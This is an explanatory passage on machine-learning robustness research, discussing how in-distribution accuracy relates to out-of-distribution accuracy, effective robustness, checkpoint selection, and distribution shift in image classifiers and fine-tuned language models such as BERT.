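### How the severity of the shift changes the ranking

In *CNS-Bench*, a less accurate model can be more robust than a more accurate one, depending on which score is used. The benchmark uses an image generator to gradually apply 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog and cartoon style, to pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. It uses Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption error and relative corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet scores 1.

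| Model | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, strongest shift | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 79% | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 81% | 0.420 | 0.230 |

The two error scores rank these models in opposite orders. Based on the relative score, the paper calls ConvNeXt less robust than DeiT3 "despite having a higher ID accuracy". But averaged over all severities, ConvNeXt classifies more images correctly, 89% compared with 87% for DeiT3. CLIP is the least accurate of the three without any shift and the most accurate under the strongest shift, so an average over severities would mislead someone who expected mostly severe conditions.

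The ranking of models can also change with the strength of a single kind of shift. As the images became more like paintings, a standard vision transformer went from doing better than the other architectures to doing worse.

CLIP's result warrants some caution. The generator sometimes produces images that no longer show the intended object, and the filter that removes them relies partly on CLIP's features. The filter may also discard some images that are hard for CLIP to classify. The comparison between ConvNeXt and DeiT3 doesn't have this problem.

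### Stability that follows from accuracy

Measures of stability have a different connection to accuracy, which needs no trend across models. Suppose that a test contains two versions of each question, and that a model answers each version correctly with probability p, independently of the other. The model gets the first right and the second wrong with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same probability. The two versions therefore disagree in correctness with probability

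2p(1 − p).

With five independent versions, the model is consistently right or consistently wrong with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵.

| Accuracy (p) | Two versions disagree | Five versions all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 42% | 17% |
| 90% | 18% | 59% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 77% |

Above 50% accuracy, this imaginary model's answers become more stable as its accuracy rises, even though it has no special ability to handle rewordings. The same problem affects studies of prompt sensitivity that compare flip rates across language models of different accuracy.

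Real answers aren't independent, because some questions are easier than others. A model that always gets the same 70% of questions right has no disagreements at all, compared with the 42% that independence predicts. To show that a model is stable beyond what its accuracy implies, a study must therefore subtract the disagreement expected by chance. If accuracy is p on the original questions and q on the altered ones, the expected disagreement is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and one can report

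κ = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance. *Beyond accuracy*, another paper by Geirhos and colleagues (2020), used it to compare the mistakes of image networks with those of people. The same calculation works for one model on two versions of a test.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is 70% accurate on both versions and 21% of its answers change between right and wrong, while model B is 90% accurate and 12% change. Model B is more stable by the raw count. But if correctness on one version were independent of correctness on the other, 42% of A's answers and 18% of B's would change, so κ is 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B. To show that accuracy brings additional stability, a study would need to find that κ, or a similar adjusted score, also rises with accuracy.

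*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa is undefined when both accuracies are 100% and can't be high when they differ substantially. Kappa is also imprecise for very accurate models because it depends on so few mistakes, only about ten in each version at 95% accuracy on 200 questions.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on Hendrycks and Dietterich's flip rates. With 1,000 possible classes, two independent wrong answers would seldom match, so the chance of a flip is close to 1 − p². ResNet-50 should then flip about 62% as often as AlexNet, and the measured figure is 58%. For ResNeXt-101, the prediction is 55% and the measured figure is 43%. Accuracy could therefore account for nearly all of ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet, but not all of ResNeXt-101's. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so flips are much rarer than independence implies. The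 check assumes that this reduces every network's flips by the same factor.

Another approach measures stability inside the network, without labels. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) record the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image, then find the radius of the smallest ball that contains the lists for all altered versions of the image. A smaller radius means a more stable network. Across the CLIP and DINOv2 models they tested, average accuracy on altered images varied roughly linearly with such scores.

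### Which measure suits which decision

Someone deploying a model usually needs OOD accuracy, because it determines how many answers will be wrong in use. The test should match the expected severity and mix of cases, since an average can hide groups on which more accurate models do worse, as Salaudeen and colleagues found. The drop in accuracy is useful for estimating how far the original test overstates performance in use. If users may ask the same question in several ways and need consistent answers, the raw flip rate matters too, even if accuracy alone explains it.

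Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that ID accuracy can help choose the best model when the linear trend holds, but doesn't by itself give that model's actual accuracy under the shift. ID accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the best model is good enough.

Researchers studying the causes of robustness need effective robustness, which controls for ID accuracy. *Models Out Of Line* describes models that exceed the trend as "exceptionally rare". But the measure is a poor guide to deployment, because a model above the trend can still have low OOD accuracy.

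These distinctions resolve only part of the dispute. Miller and colleagues' claim about OOD accuracy is compatible with Taori and colleagues' finding that few methods improve effective robustness. But the vertical lines that Wenzel and colleagues found and the falling lines that Teney and colleagues found are patterns in OOD accuracy itself, so a change of measure can't explain them.

The choice between OOD accuracy and effective robustness matters less for the last checkpoints of one run. If two checkpoints have ID accuracies of 90% and 90.5%, a trend with a slope of 0.7 through the origin of the probit plot predicts OOD accuracies only about half a point apart. If their actual OOD accuracies differ by more than that, both measures will favour the same checkpoint.

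## Does the correlation hold among checkpoints of one vision model?

Miller and colleagues found that longer training moved networks along the linear trend, but their checkpoints ran from the first pass through the data to the 350th. An engineer usually chooses among the last few, whose ID accuracies may differ by less than a point. Even if the correlation is nearly perfect over the whole range, it can be close to useless for choosing among those few.

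### How a narrow range weakens a correlation

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Suppose that a model's OOD accuracy is a straight-line function of its ID accuracy, plus some scatter unrelated to ID accuracy. If the correlation across a broad set of models is r, the line accounts for a share r² of the variance in OOD accuracy, and the scatter for the remaining 1 − r². Now take a narrower set of models in which the spread (standard deviation) of ID accuracy is only u times as large, while the scatter stays the same. The line's contribution falls to r²u², and the correlation becomes

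r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For r = 0.99 and u = 1/20, the numerator is 0.0495 and the denominator is √(0.0199 + 0.00245), or about 0.15, so the correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.33.

If ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across many models and the line has a slope of 1, a correlation of 0.99 implies scatter of about 1.4 points around the line. That is small compared with 10 points, but large compared with the half-point spread among a run's last checkpoints. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the model with higher ID accuracy in a random pair also has higher OOD accuracy about 95% of the time across the many models, but about 61% of the time among the last checkpoints. Picking the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy out of ten would gain about 0.8 points of OOD accuracy over a random pick, on average. Picking the one with the highest OOD accuracy would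 gain about 2.3 points, so the regret from selecting on ID accuracy would be about 1.5 points.

The calculation assumes that checkpoints of one run scatter around the line as widely as unrelated models do. The checkpoints share an architecture and training data, so they may scatter less. If the scatter also shrank to a twentieth of its size, the correlation would still be 0.99. Only measurements on real runs can show how much the checkpoints scatter.

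Liu and colleagues, who proved that no rule using only source data is always best, measured this correlation. They trained image classifiers on three domains, such as three styles of picture, and tested them on a fourth. They saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs. Among the checkpoints within half a point of each run's best validation accuracy, they computed the rank correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on the unseen domain.

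| Dataset | Runs with enough near-tied checkpoints | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 104 of 180 | −0.05 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 128 of 180 | +0.14 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife at four camera locations) | 74 of 180 | +0.07 |

These correlations are even lower than the 0.33 in the example, though each run contributes only about seven checkpoints, and noise in the validation scores also brings the correlations closer to zero. Over a whole run, ID accuracy does distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. On OfficeHome, the checkpoints with the highest validation accuracy averaged 61% on the unseen domain, while untrained networks got about 2%. But validation accuracy hardly helps to rank checkpoints whose validation scores are close.

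### How much of a small difference is real

One difficulty is that small differences in measured accuracy may not reflect real differences between the models. To distinguish the two, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

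To test whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Retraining many times and keeping the highest-scoring network would therefore improve accuracy on new images by almost nothing.

The explanation is that the networks' errors are close to independent. One test image, for instance, was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and the test set has n images, independent errors alone produce a variance in test accuracy of

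(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

Subtracting the variance expected from independent errors leaves the variance due to real differences between the networks, apart from a negligible correction factor. For the 64-pass runs, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points if errors were independent, and the observed value is 0.149. Real differences therefore have a standard deviation of only about 0.033 points, and roughly 95% of the variance is noise from the finite test set.

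Across networks, the standard deviation of true ID accuracy is 0.22 times that of measured ID accuracy, so the two correlate at 0.22. Even if true ID accuracy completely determined OOD accuracy, measured ID accuracy would correlate with OOD accuracy at only about 0.22. Reducing the noise to the size of the real differences would require a test set about 19 times as large, or about 190,000 images.

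Short training and unstable training were exceptions. After four passes through the training data, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points out of an observed 0.56, so a higher score usually did mean a better network. Training was unstable when Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, and the real standard deviation between runs was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

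Identically trained networks differ more in accuracy under distribution shift than on the ID test. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. Their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary validation images, 0.071 on the rebuilt test set ImageNet-V2, and 0.257 on sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.257, a typical group of 50 runs contains two networks whose accuracies on sketches differ by more than a point. Jordan could not explain why the differences are larger under shift. Networks with practically the same ID accuracy can therefore have real differences in robustness, which matter when selecting among them.

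Unlike models from repeated runs, checkpoints from one run share most of their mistakes and differ in how long they have trained. Studies that track robustness during a run show how further training affects it.

### Effective robustness that fades

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet, and on ImageNet after pretraining on Google's much larger image collection. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random starting weights.

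The networks trained from scratch stayed near the linear trend throughout, consistent with the findings of Miller and colleagues. The pretrained networks rose above it, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning, and then fell back toward it. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, they had lost this advantage by the end. One network that finished with no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 kept some on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, the set of artworks and other renditions. The peak was higher for larger networks and for networks pretrained on larger, more varied datasets, which fits the third view.

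ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising while effective robustness fell, so the fall is a weak argument for stopping early. Take the invented trend with slope 0.7 from the earlier sections. A checkpoint with 80% ID accuracy and 76% OOD accuracy is 3.8 points above the trend, which predicts 72.2%. If further training brings it to 90% and 81.5%, it is exactly on the trend and has no effective robustness left, but its OOD accuracy is 5.5 points higher. In such a run, the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy is the right choice for someone who wants OOD accuracy.

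The mid-run checkpoints got different images right than ordinary models did. Mania and Sra had attributed the linear trend to models making similar mistakes. Andreassen and colleagues found that this similarity broke down at the peak of effective robustness and returned by the end of fine-tuning. Their best mid-run network correctly classified a tenth of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in their comparison got wrong. Those images made up about 5% of the total.

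Mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data reduced how much a network forgot from pretraining, but did not improve its effective robustness. Without the mixing, one network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With the mixing, its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%. Varying the difficulty of the examples during training did not preserve the robustness advantage at high accuracy either. These results suggest that accuracy on the pretraining task is a poor measure of whatever the network loses during fine-tuning.

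### Robustness that arrives late

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) describes what looks like the opposite pattern and concludes that "robustness matures later than accuracy". Ponnock trained small vision transformers to predict the labels of 100 ImageNet classes while also copying a pretrained network's attention maps, which record how much each part of an image draws on every other part. Ponnock measured robustness as the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, averaged over four natural shifts.

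Training stopped when validation accuracy had not improved by at least 0.1 points for 25 passes through the data. This kind of rule is common, but the stopping point varied widely. Three runs that differed only in their random seed stopped after about 145, 220 and 290 passes. Ponnock then repeated each run without the rule. The repeats matched the original validation scores exactly up to the old stopping point, so they show how the original runs would have continued.

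| Passes when the rule stopped the run | ID accuracy, kept checkpoint | ID accuracy, full 300 passes | Ratio, kept checkpoint | Ratio, full 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 82.5% | 88.5% | 0.437 | 0.490 |
| 220 | 86.1% | 87.9% | 0.459 | 0.490 |
| 290 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 0.478 | 0.485 |

Fine-tuned networks that started from the pretrained weights scored between 0.491 and 0.496. Copying attention therefore seemed to produce clearly less robust networks when the rule set the stopping point, but most of that gap closed once the runs finished. Across 15 runs, including some with an added training penalty, the correlation between stopping time and the ratio was 0.978.

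The delay is visible within the first run. In the 55 passes around the point where the rule was triggered, the ratio rose by 3.5 points and ID accuracy by only 1.2. Over all the training that the rule cut off, however, the ratio rose by 5.3 points and ID accuracy by 6.0. The rule therefore worked badly for accuracy as well as robustness, because it treated a slow, noisy climb as a plateau while the learning rate was still 59% of its maximum. The highest ratio Ponnock measured in that run came at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so an engineer who completed the run and kept the most accurate checkpoint would have done well on both measures. This is evidence against stopping when the rule did, but it gives little reason to distrust accuracy when choosing among the checkpoints of a completed run.

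Ponnock's results seem to conflict with those of Andreassen and colleagues mostly because the two studies used different measures. Andreassen and colleagues used the residual, which is the distance above the trend, and Ponnock used the ratio. The first run's results on ImageNet-Sketch show how the residual and the ratio can move in opposite directions. The prediction below comes from a probit line through one network trained from scratch and one fine-tuned network in Ponnock's study.

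| | Kept by the stopping rule | After the full schedule |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on sketches | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| Ratio | 0.396 | 0.445 |
| Accuracy the line predicts | 21.8% | 37.1% |
| Residual | +10.9 points | +2.3 points |

Accuracy on sketches rose by 6.7 points, enough to raise the ratio. But the line predicted a rise of 15 points given the gain in ID accuracy, so the residual shrank. Ponnock repeated the analysis with residuals over all four shifts and found that the correlation with stopping time turned negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models defined the trend. The reference models are few and cover a narrow range of accuracies, so the size of these correlations is uncertain, but all were negative. In both Ponnock's study and that of Andreassen and colleagues, further training raised OOD accuracy but lowered effective robustness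 as measured by the residual, so Ponnock does not claim to contradict them.

ID accuracy still left much unexplained. At about 82.5% ID accuracy, the three networks that copied attention had ratios from 0.437 to 0.480. Two fine-tuned checkpoints with ID accuracies of 87.1% and 87.2% differed by 2 points in the ratio, and the one with the higher ratio was only partway through its training schedule. The study used one small architecture and three seeds, so these figures show that such differences occur but not how large they usually are.

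### Runs in which robustness itself falls

In other runs, further training lowers performance on shifted data. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) trained networks to reconstruct medical images from a quarter of the usual scanner measurements. For several shifts, they report that ID performance kept improving slightly late in training while OOD performance dropped sharply. They call this distributional overfitting and recommend stopping early, because an earlier checkpoint can be almost as good on ID data and much better on OOD data.

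This pattern defeats selection by accuracy most directly. The validation score never falls, as it ordinarily would with overfitting, so the rule keeps choosing later and worse checkpoints. However, the task was reconstruction, where the score measures image quality, and the pattern may be less common in classification. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) tracked vision transformers during fine-tuning on one style of image and tested them on other styles. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and levelled off at a lower value, and then both declined slightly.

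A model's accuracy before fine-tuning may matter too. Andreassen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned networks that had to learn the task's classes from scratch, so early checkpoints had low accuracy both in and out of distribution. CLIP can already classify the images before fine-tuning, so it has more OOD accuracy to lose, as Wortsman and colleagues showed.

Adversarial robustness follows a different course from OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models in seven ways on five other datasets and tested them under an attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. On Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects, four of the methods reached about 90% accuracy on unaltered images within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on unaltered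 images would therefore lose more than half of the peak accuracy under attack. The trade-off was mild on CIFAR-10 and stronger on Caltech-256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds. Li and colleagues suggest that networks first adapt the general features they learned in pretraining, then gain the last few points of accuracy from fragile details, much as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues.

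Those models had no training against attacks. Engineers who do train against attacks still need to choose a checkpoint carefully, because adversarial robustness shows its own overfitting. Ponnock cites *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) for this. Unlike testing on a natural shift, testing against an attack needs no new photographs, so an engineer can attack the ordinary validation images at each checkpoint and select by the resulting accuracy.

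### Selection rules compared

For natural shifts, the practical test is to apply several checkpoint-selection rules to the same training runs and compare the checkpoints they keep. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, distinguishes between ordinary selection by ID accuracy, which uses held-out images from the training domains, and selection by accuracy on a domain that the engineer deliberately leaves out of training.

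Liu and colleagues used the former as their baseline and compared it with rules based on the quality of a model's probabilities. One rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and another keeps the best-calibrated checkpoint, whose confidence most closely matches how often it is right. Their own rule first discards every checkpoint more than half a point below the best validation accuracy, then picks among the rest by a combination of loss and calibration. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domain, over 180 runs per dataset.

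| Rule | OfficeHome | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | 60.9% | 80.7% | 42.7% |
| Lowest validation loss | 60.4% | 80.0% | 42.8% |
| Best calibration | 2.6% | 73.6% | 41.4% |
| Near-best accuracy, then loss and calibration | 61.1% | 80.6% | 43.0% |

Selecting by calibration alone works badly on OfficeHome because it usually picks the untrained network, whose predictions are rarely right but also have very low confidence. The other three rules are within a point of one another on every dataset. Liu and colleagues developed their rule on PACS, so the other two datasets are the fair test. On those, it scored 0.21 points higher than selection by accuracy (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50). It improved the probabilities more clearly than the accuracy. The comparison doesn't include the best available checkpoint in each run, so we can't calculate any rule's selection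 regret from it.

The averages are nearly equal, but single runs differ more. Although the new rule never lost more than half a point of validation accuracy, it lost accuracy on the unseen domain in 118 of the 540 runs, and at least a point in 76 of those. A half-point tolerance on ID data evidently does not keep the loss on other data within half a point.

For PACS, Liu and colleagues also calculated the expected accuracy of choosing at random among the near-tied checkpoints. It was 80.4%, compared with 80.7% for the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and 80.0% for the earliest of the near-ties. Selecting by validation accuracy therefore beat random choice by 0.3 points even among these near-ties, on the dataset where the rank correlation was highest. That gain is about what one would expect from a weak correlation. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints made a bigger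 difference in a separate set of OfficeHome runs, raising accuracy from 60.9% to 62.6%.

Wenzel and colleagues had found that accuracy on other OOD datasets was the best guide to accuracy on an unseen one, which suggests that a validation set imitating the shift might help choose a better checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tried leave-one-out validation for two training methods on two datasets. For each, they trained extra models without one of the source domains, tested them on that domain after each stage of training, and used the results to choose a checkpoint from the main run.

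| Training method and dataset | Ordinary validation accuracy | Accuracy on a left-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, OfficeHome | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Standard training, TerraIncognita | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| VREx, OfficeHome | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| VREx, TerraIncognita | 40.5% | 39.9% |

VREx encourages similar error across the training domains. The 216 additional training runs improved calibration but not accuracy. A likely reason is that this procedure never scores the available checkpoints. It chooses how long to train based on other runs, which can't show which of two late checkpoints happened to be more robust.

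Engineers sometimes have no validation images for choosing a checkpoint. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, fine-tuned CLIP on 16 labelled photographs per ImageNet class. Training accuracy kept rising, so selecting by it meant keeping the last checkpoint. Checkpoints from the third to the seventh passes through the training data were better than the last one on ID test images and, by a wider margin, on OOD images. A held-out ID set would also have favoured an earlier checkpoint, so the problem was selecting by training accuracy.

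As a substitute, they collected web images for each class from a public collection. Accuracy on these fell from the start of fine-tuning, so selecting by it alone would have kept the original CLIP. They combined the two signals instead. If G is a checkpoint's training accuracy minus the lowest in the run, and P is the same difference for the web images, the score is

2GP / (G + P).

This is the harmonic mean, which is high only when both numbers are. The score selected the checkpoint from the third pass, which had 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 60.9% on four shifted test sets. Without subtracting the minimum values, the same formula gave 72.2% and 60.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that a single checkpoint rarely had both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy, even when they used the test results to choose.

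## Does the correlation carry over to fine-tuned language models?

Most comparisons of separately trained language models date from 2019 to 2023, when researchers usually fine-tuned a model such as BERT on labelled examples of one task. For question answering, the trends were nearly as tight as those for images. Results for other tasks were less regular, and models adapted to the same task in different ways did not always follow the same trend.

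### Question answering on new text

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "11" and a model answers "11 kids", 50% of the model's words are right and it has found 100% of the words in the right answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two percentages, which is 67% here.

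Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the original SQuAD procedure to make four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. The passages came from other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, with one source per set. They gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions as before and matched the lengths of the passages, so the source of the text was the main difference. They ran more than 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard on all four sets. They also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, to check whether the new questions were simply harder.

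| Source of new passages | Average drop, models | Slope of the line | R² | Drop, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 points | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.7 points |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 3.0 |

These results closely resemble those for rebuilt image test sets. Models that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on every new test set, and on Amazon reviews they lost fewer points. BiDAF, an older model, fell from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on Amazon, while a large BERT model fell from 92.7 to 80.8. Using the probit scale raised the R² of the fit on Amazon to 0.94. People lost only about three points on Reddit and Amazon, so unclear questions can't explain most of the models' losses. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required also explained little of the drop.

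The ranking was less reliable among the top models. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score, 95.1, followed by a variant called XLNet-123 with 94.9. On Amazon reviews, however, XLNet scored 81.7 and the variant 85.7. XLNet's score also fell by nearly 10 points on New York Times articles, while BERT's fell by about 2.

### Different trends for different ways of adapting a model

All of those leaderboard models had trained on SQuAD. A language model can also do the task with little or no training on it, which was rarely possible for image classifiers before CLIP. Awadalla and colleagues compared over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. They adapted the models in several ways:

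- In standard fine-tuning, they added a layer that marks where the answer starts and ends, and trained the whole network on SQuAD.
- In prompt fine-tuning, they trained the existing network to write out the answer, without adding a layer.
- In in-context learning, they put a few solved examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.
- In zero-shot use, they gave the model only the passage and the question.

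Among models fine-tuned in the standard way, SQuAD performance predicted average performance on the other datasets well, and architecture type made no visible difference. Model size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness. Methods that train only a small fraction of the weights followed the same trend, as did two training methods designed to improve robustness. These results match those of Taori and colleagues for images.

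In-context and zero-shot models followed a separate trend, scoring higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with similar SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Someone choosing between them by SQuAD score would therefore overestimate how much fine-tuning helps with unfamiliar questions. As the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models rose from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD performance improved but effective robustness fell.

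Part of this advantage may come from the choice of ID test, as Shi and colleagues found for CLIP. SQuAD is the training distribution for the fine-tuned models but not for the zero-shot ones. Even so, the best models of both kinds had similar scores on the other datasets.

The average over 15 datasets also hides differences between them. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from web searches, gains on SQuAD brought smaller gains for fine-tuned models than on average, and most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage. On DROP, whose questions often need arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that.

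### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared 13 models, ranging from simple word counts to BERT and its successor RoBERTa, on seven datasets covering sentiment, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and inference. The pretrained transformers' scores generally fell less under shift than those of the older models. In one test, models trained to judge the similarity of sentences from image captions were tested on captions from another source. The score of an LSTM, an older network that reads text word by word, fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

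Hendrycks and colleagues reject the explanation that pretrained models are more robust simply because they are more accurate, arguing that higher accuracy does not directly reduce the gap between ID and OOD scores. This argument addresses the gap rather than OOD accuracy itself. Their sentiment results are stronger evidence against relying on ID accuracy. Models trained on long film reviews from IMDb had similar accuracy on other IMDb reviews but differed widely on SST-2, which contains single sentences from professional reviews.

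They also found that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. A compressed model may therefore perform almost as well as the original on in-distribution data but noticeably worse on other data. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. But the quantity of data can't be the only explanation, because models using the older GloVe word representations were less robust than BERT, even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion.

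When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a related model, did not have smaller gaps. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) later suggested in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* that this was because the shift from single sentences in SST-2 to paragraphs in IMDb tests whether a model can handle longer text, which size doesn't help with. In their experiments, larger models improved on SST-2 but not on IMDb. When trained on IMDb instead, larger models were more robust on average across the other sentiment datasets.

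Liu, Kumar and colleagues mainly asked whether models that need fewer examples to learn a task are also more robust. They fine-tuned models on training sets of many sizes and compared OOD performance at equal ID performance, which is a test of effective robustness. The answer depended on the task and on what they changed about the model.

| Change to the model | Sentiment | Inference | Question answering |
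|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | More robust | No clear change | No clear change |
| More pretraining text for RoBERTa | More robust | More robust | No clear change |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | More robust with little data | More robust with little data | Not tested |

All three changes reduced the number of examples a model needed, although prompt-based fine-tuning did so only with small training sets. Its advantages had disappeared by about 130 examples for sentiment analysis and 1,000 for natural language inference. Individual datasets could differ even where average robustness stayed the same. For example, more pretraining text did not raise average robustness in question answering, but it did help with medical questions.

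The cells that report no clear change are consistent with the first view, because larger BERT models stayed on the same trend as smaller ones in inference and question answering, and their higher ID scores still came with higher OOD scores. The disagreement with Awadalla and colleagues is more substantial. In the sentiment and inference experiments, zero-shot models were on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, so the zero-shot advantage in question answering does not extend to every task.

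### Bent and reversed trends

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) that many earlier text benchmarks used shifts that were too mild. For example, a model they trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb reviews. They built a harder benchmark called BOSS, which has five tasks, each with one in-distribution dataset and three out-of-distribution datasets. For the out-of-distribution datasets, they looked for text that differed from the training data and caused a large drop in performance.

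They then varied model size, training length, the number of training examples and the number of trainable weights, and plotted OOD against ID performance. The table gives an example of each pattern, with the scores of a standard fine-tuned model.

| Training data | OOD test | Pattern | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Wikipedia sentences (Few-NERD) | Names in online posts (WNUT) | Straight rising line | 80 | 45 |
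| SQuAD | Questions people wrote to fool a model (AdversarialQA) | Slow rise, then a steep one | 93 | 51 |
| Sentence pairs from many kinds of text (MNLI) | Sentence pairs people wrote to fool a model (ANLI) | V shape | 89 | 36 |
| Online comments (Civil Comments) | Comments a program altered to fool a model (AdvCivil) | Falling lines | 87 | 57 |

The straight line was the most common pattern, appearing for every shift in sentiment analysis and in finding names, and for most shifts in detecting toxic comments. Its slope was below 1, so the drop in performance under shift grew as models improved. The drop did not grow this way on the Amazon questions of Miller, Krauth and colleagues.

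All the question-answering shifts produced the bent line, and Awadalla and colleagues saw a similar pattern on DROP. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on the ID data, and more general knowledge of the task later. Since the line rises throughout, the more accurate model is still the better choice. But a straight line fitted to the weaker models would underestimate how well the best ones do on the shifted data.

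The V shape appeared mainly in inference tasks, where a model must determine whether one sentence implies another. As ID accuracy rose, OOD accuracy first fell and then recovered. The proposed explanation is a distractor task, an easier problem that has many of the same answers as the real one. Here, the easier problem would be checking whether the two sentences share words. A moderately capable model would learn the easier problem, and a more capable one would learn to ignore it.

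The V is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on ANLI stayed between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among the three possible labels gets about 33%. Even a model with 89% accuracy on MNLI scored only 36% on ANLI, so none of these models was useful there. The falling part of the V also covers weaker models, which an engineer would be unlikely to deploy.

Among the toxic comments, more accurate models did worse on the altered test set. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that help on ordinary comments but are removed by the alterations. How the test was built may also contribute. If a program keeps the changes that fool one accurate classifier, other accurate classifiers may fail on the same examples because they make similar mistakes. The result is therefore more relevant to people deliberately evading a filter than to changes in what people discuss.

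The shifts in BOSS were chosen to be difficult, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often each pattern occurs in practice. However, its results show that the linear trend is not limited to mild shifts.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Two models can also have almost the same ID accuracy but very different robustness, even when they share an architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

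Each MNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Finally she turned back to him" implies the hypothesis "She turned to him". A model could get this right without understanding either sentence, by checking that every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. This shortcut is called the lexical overlap heuristic.

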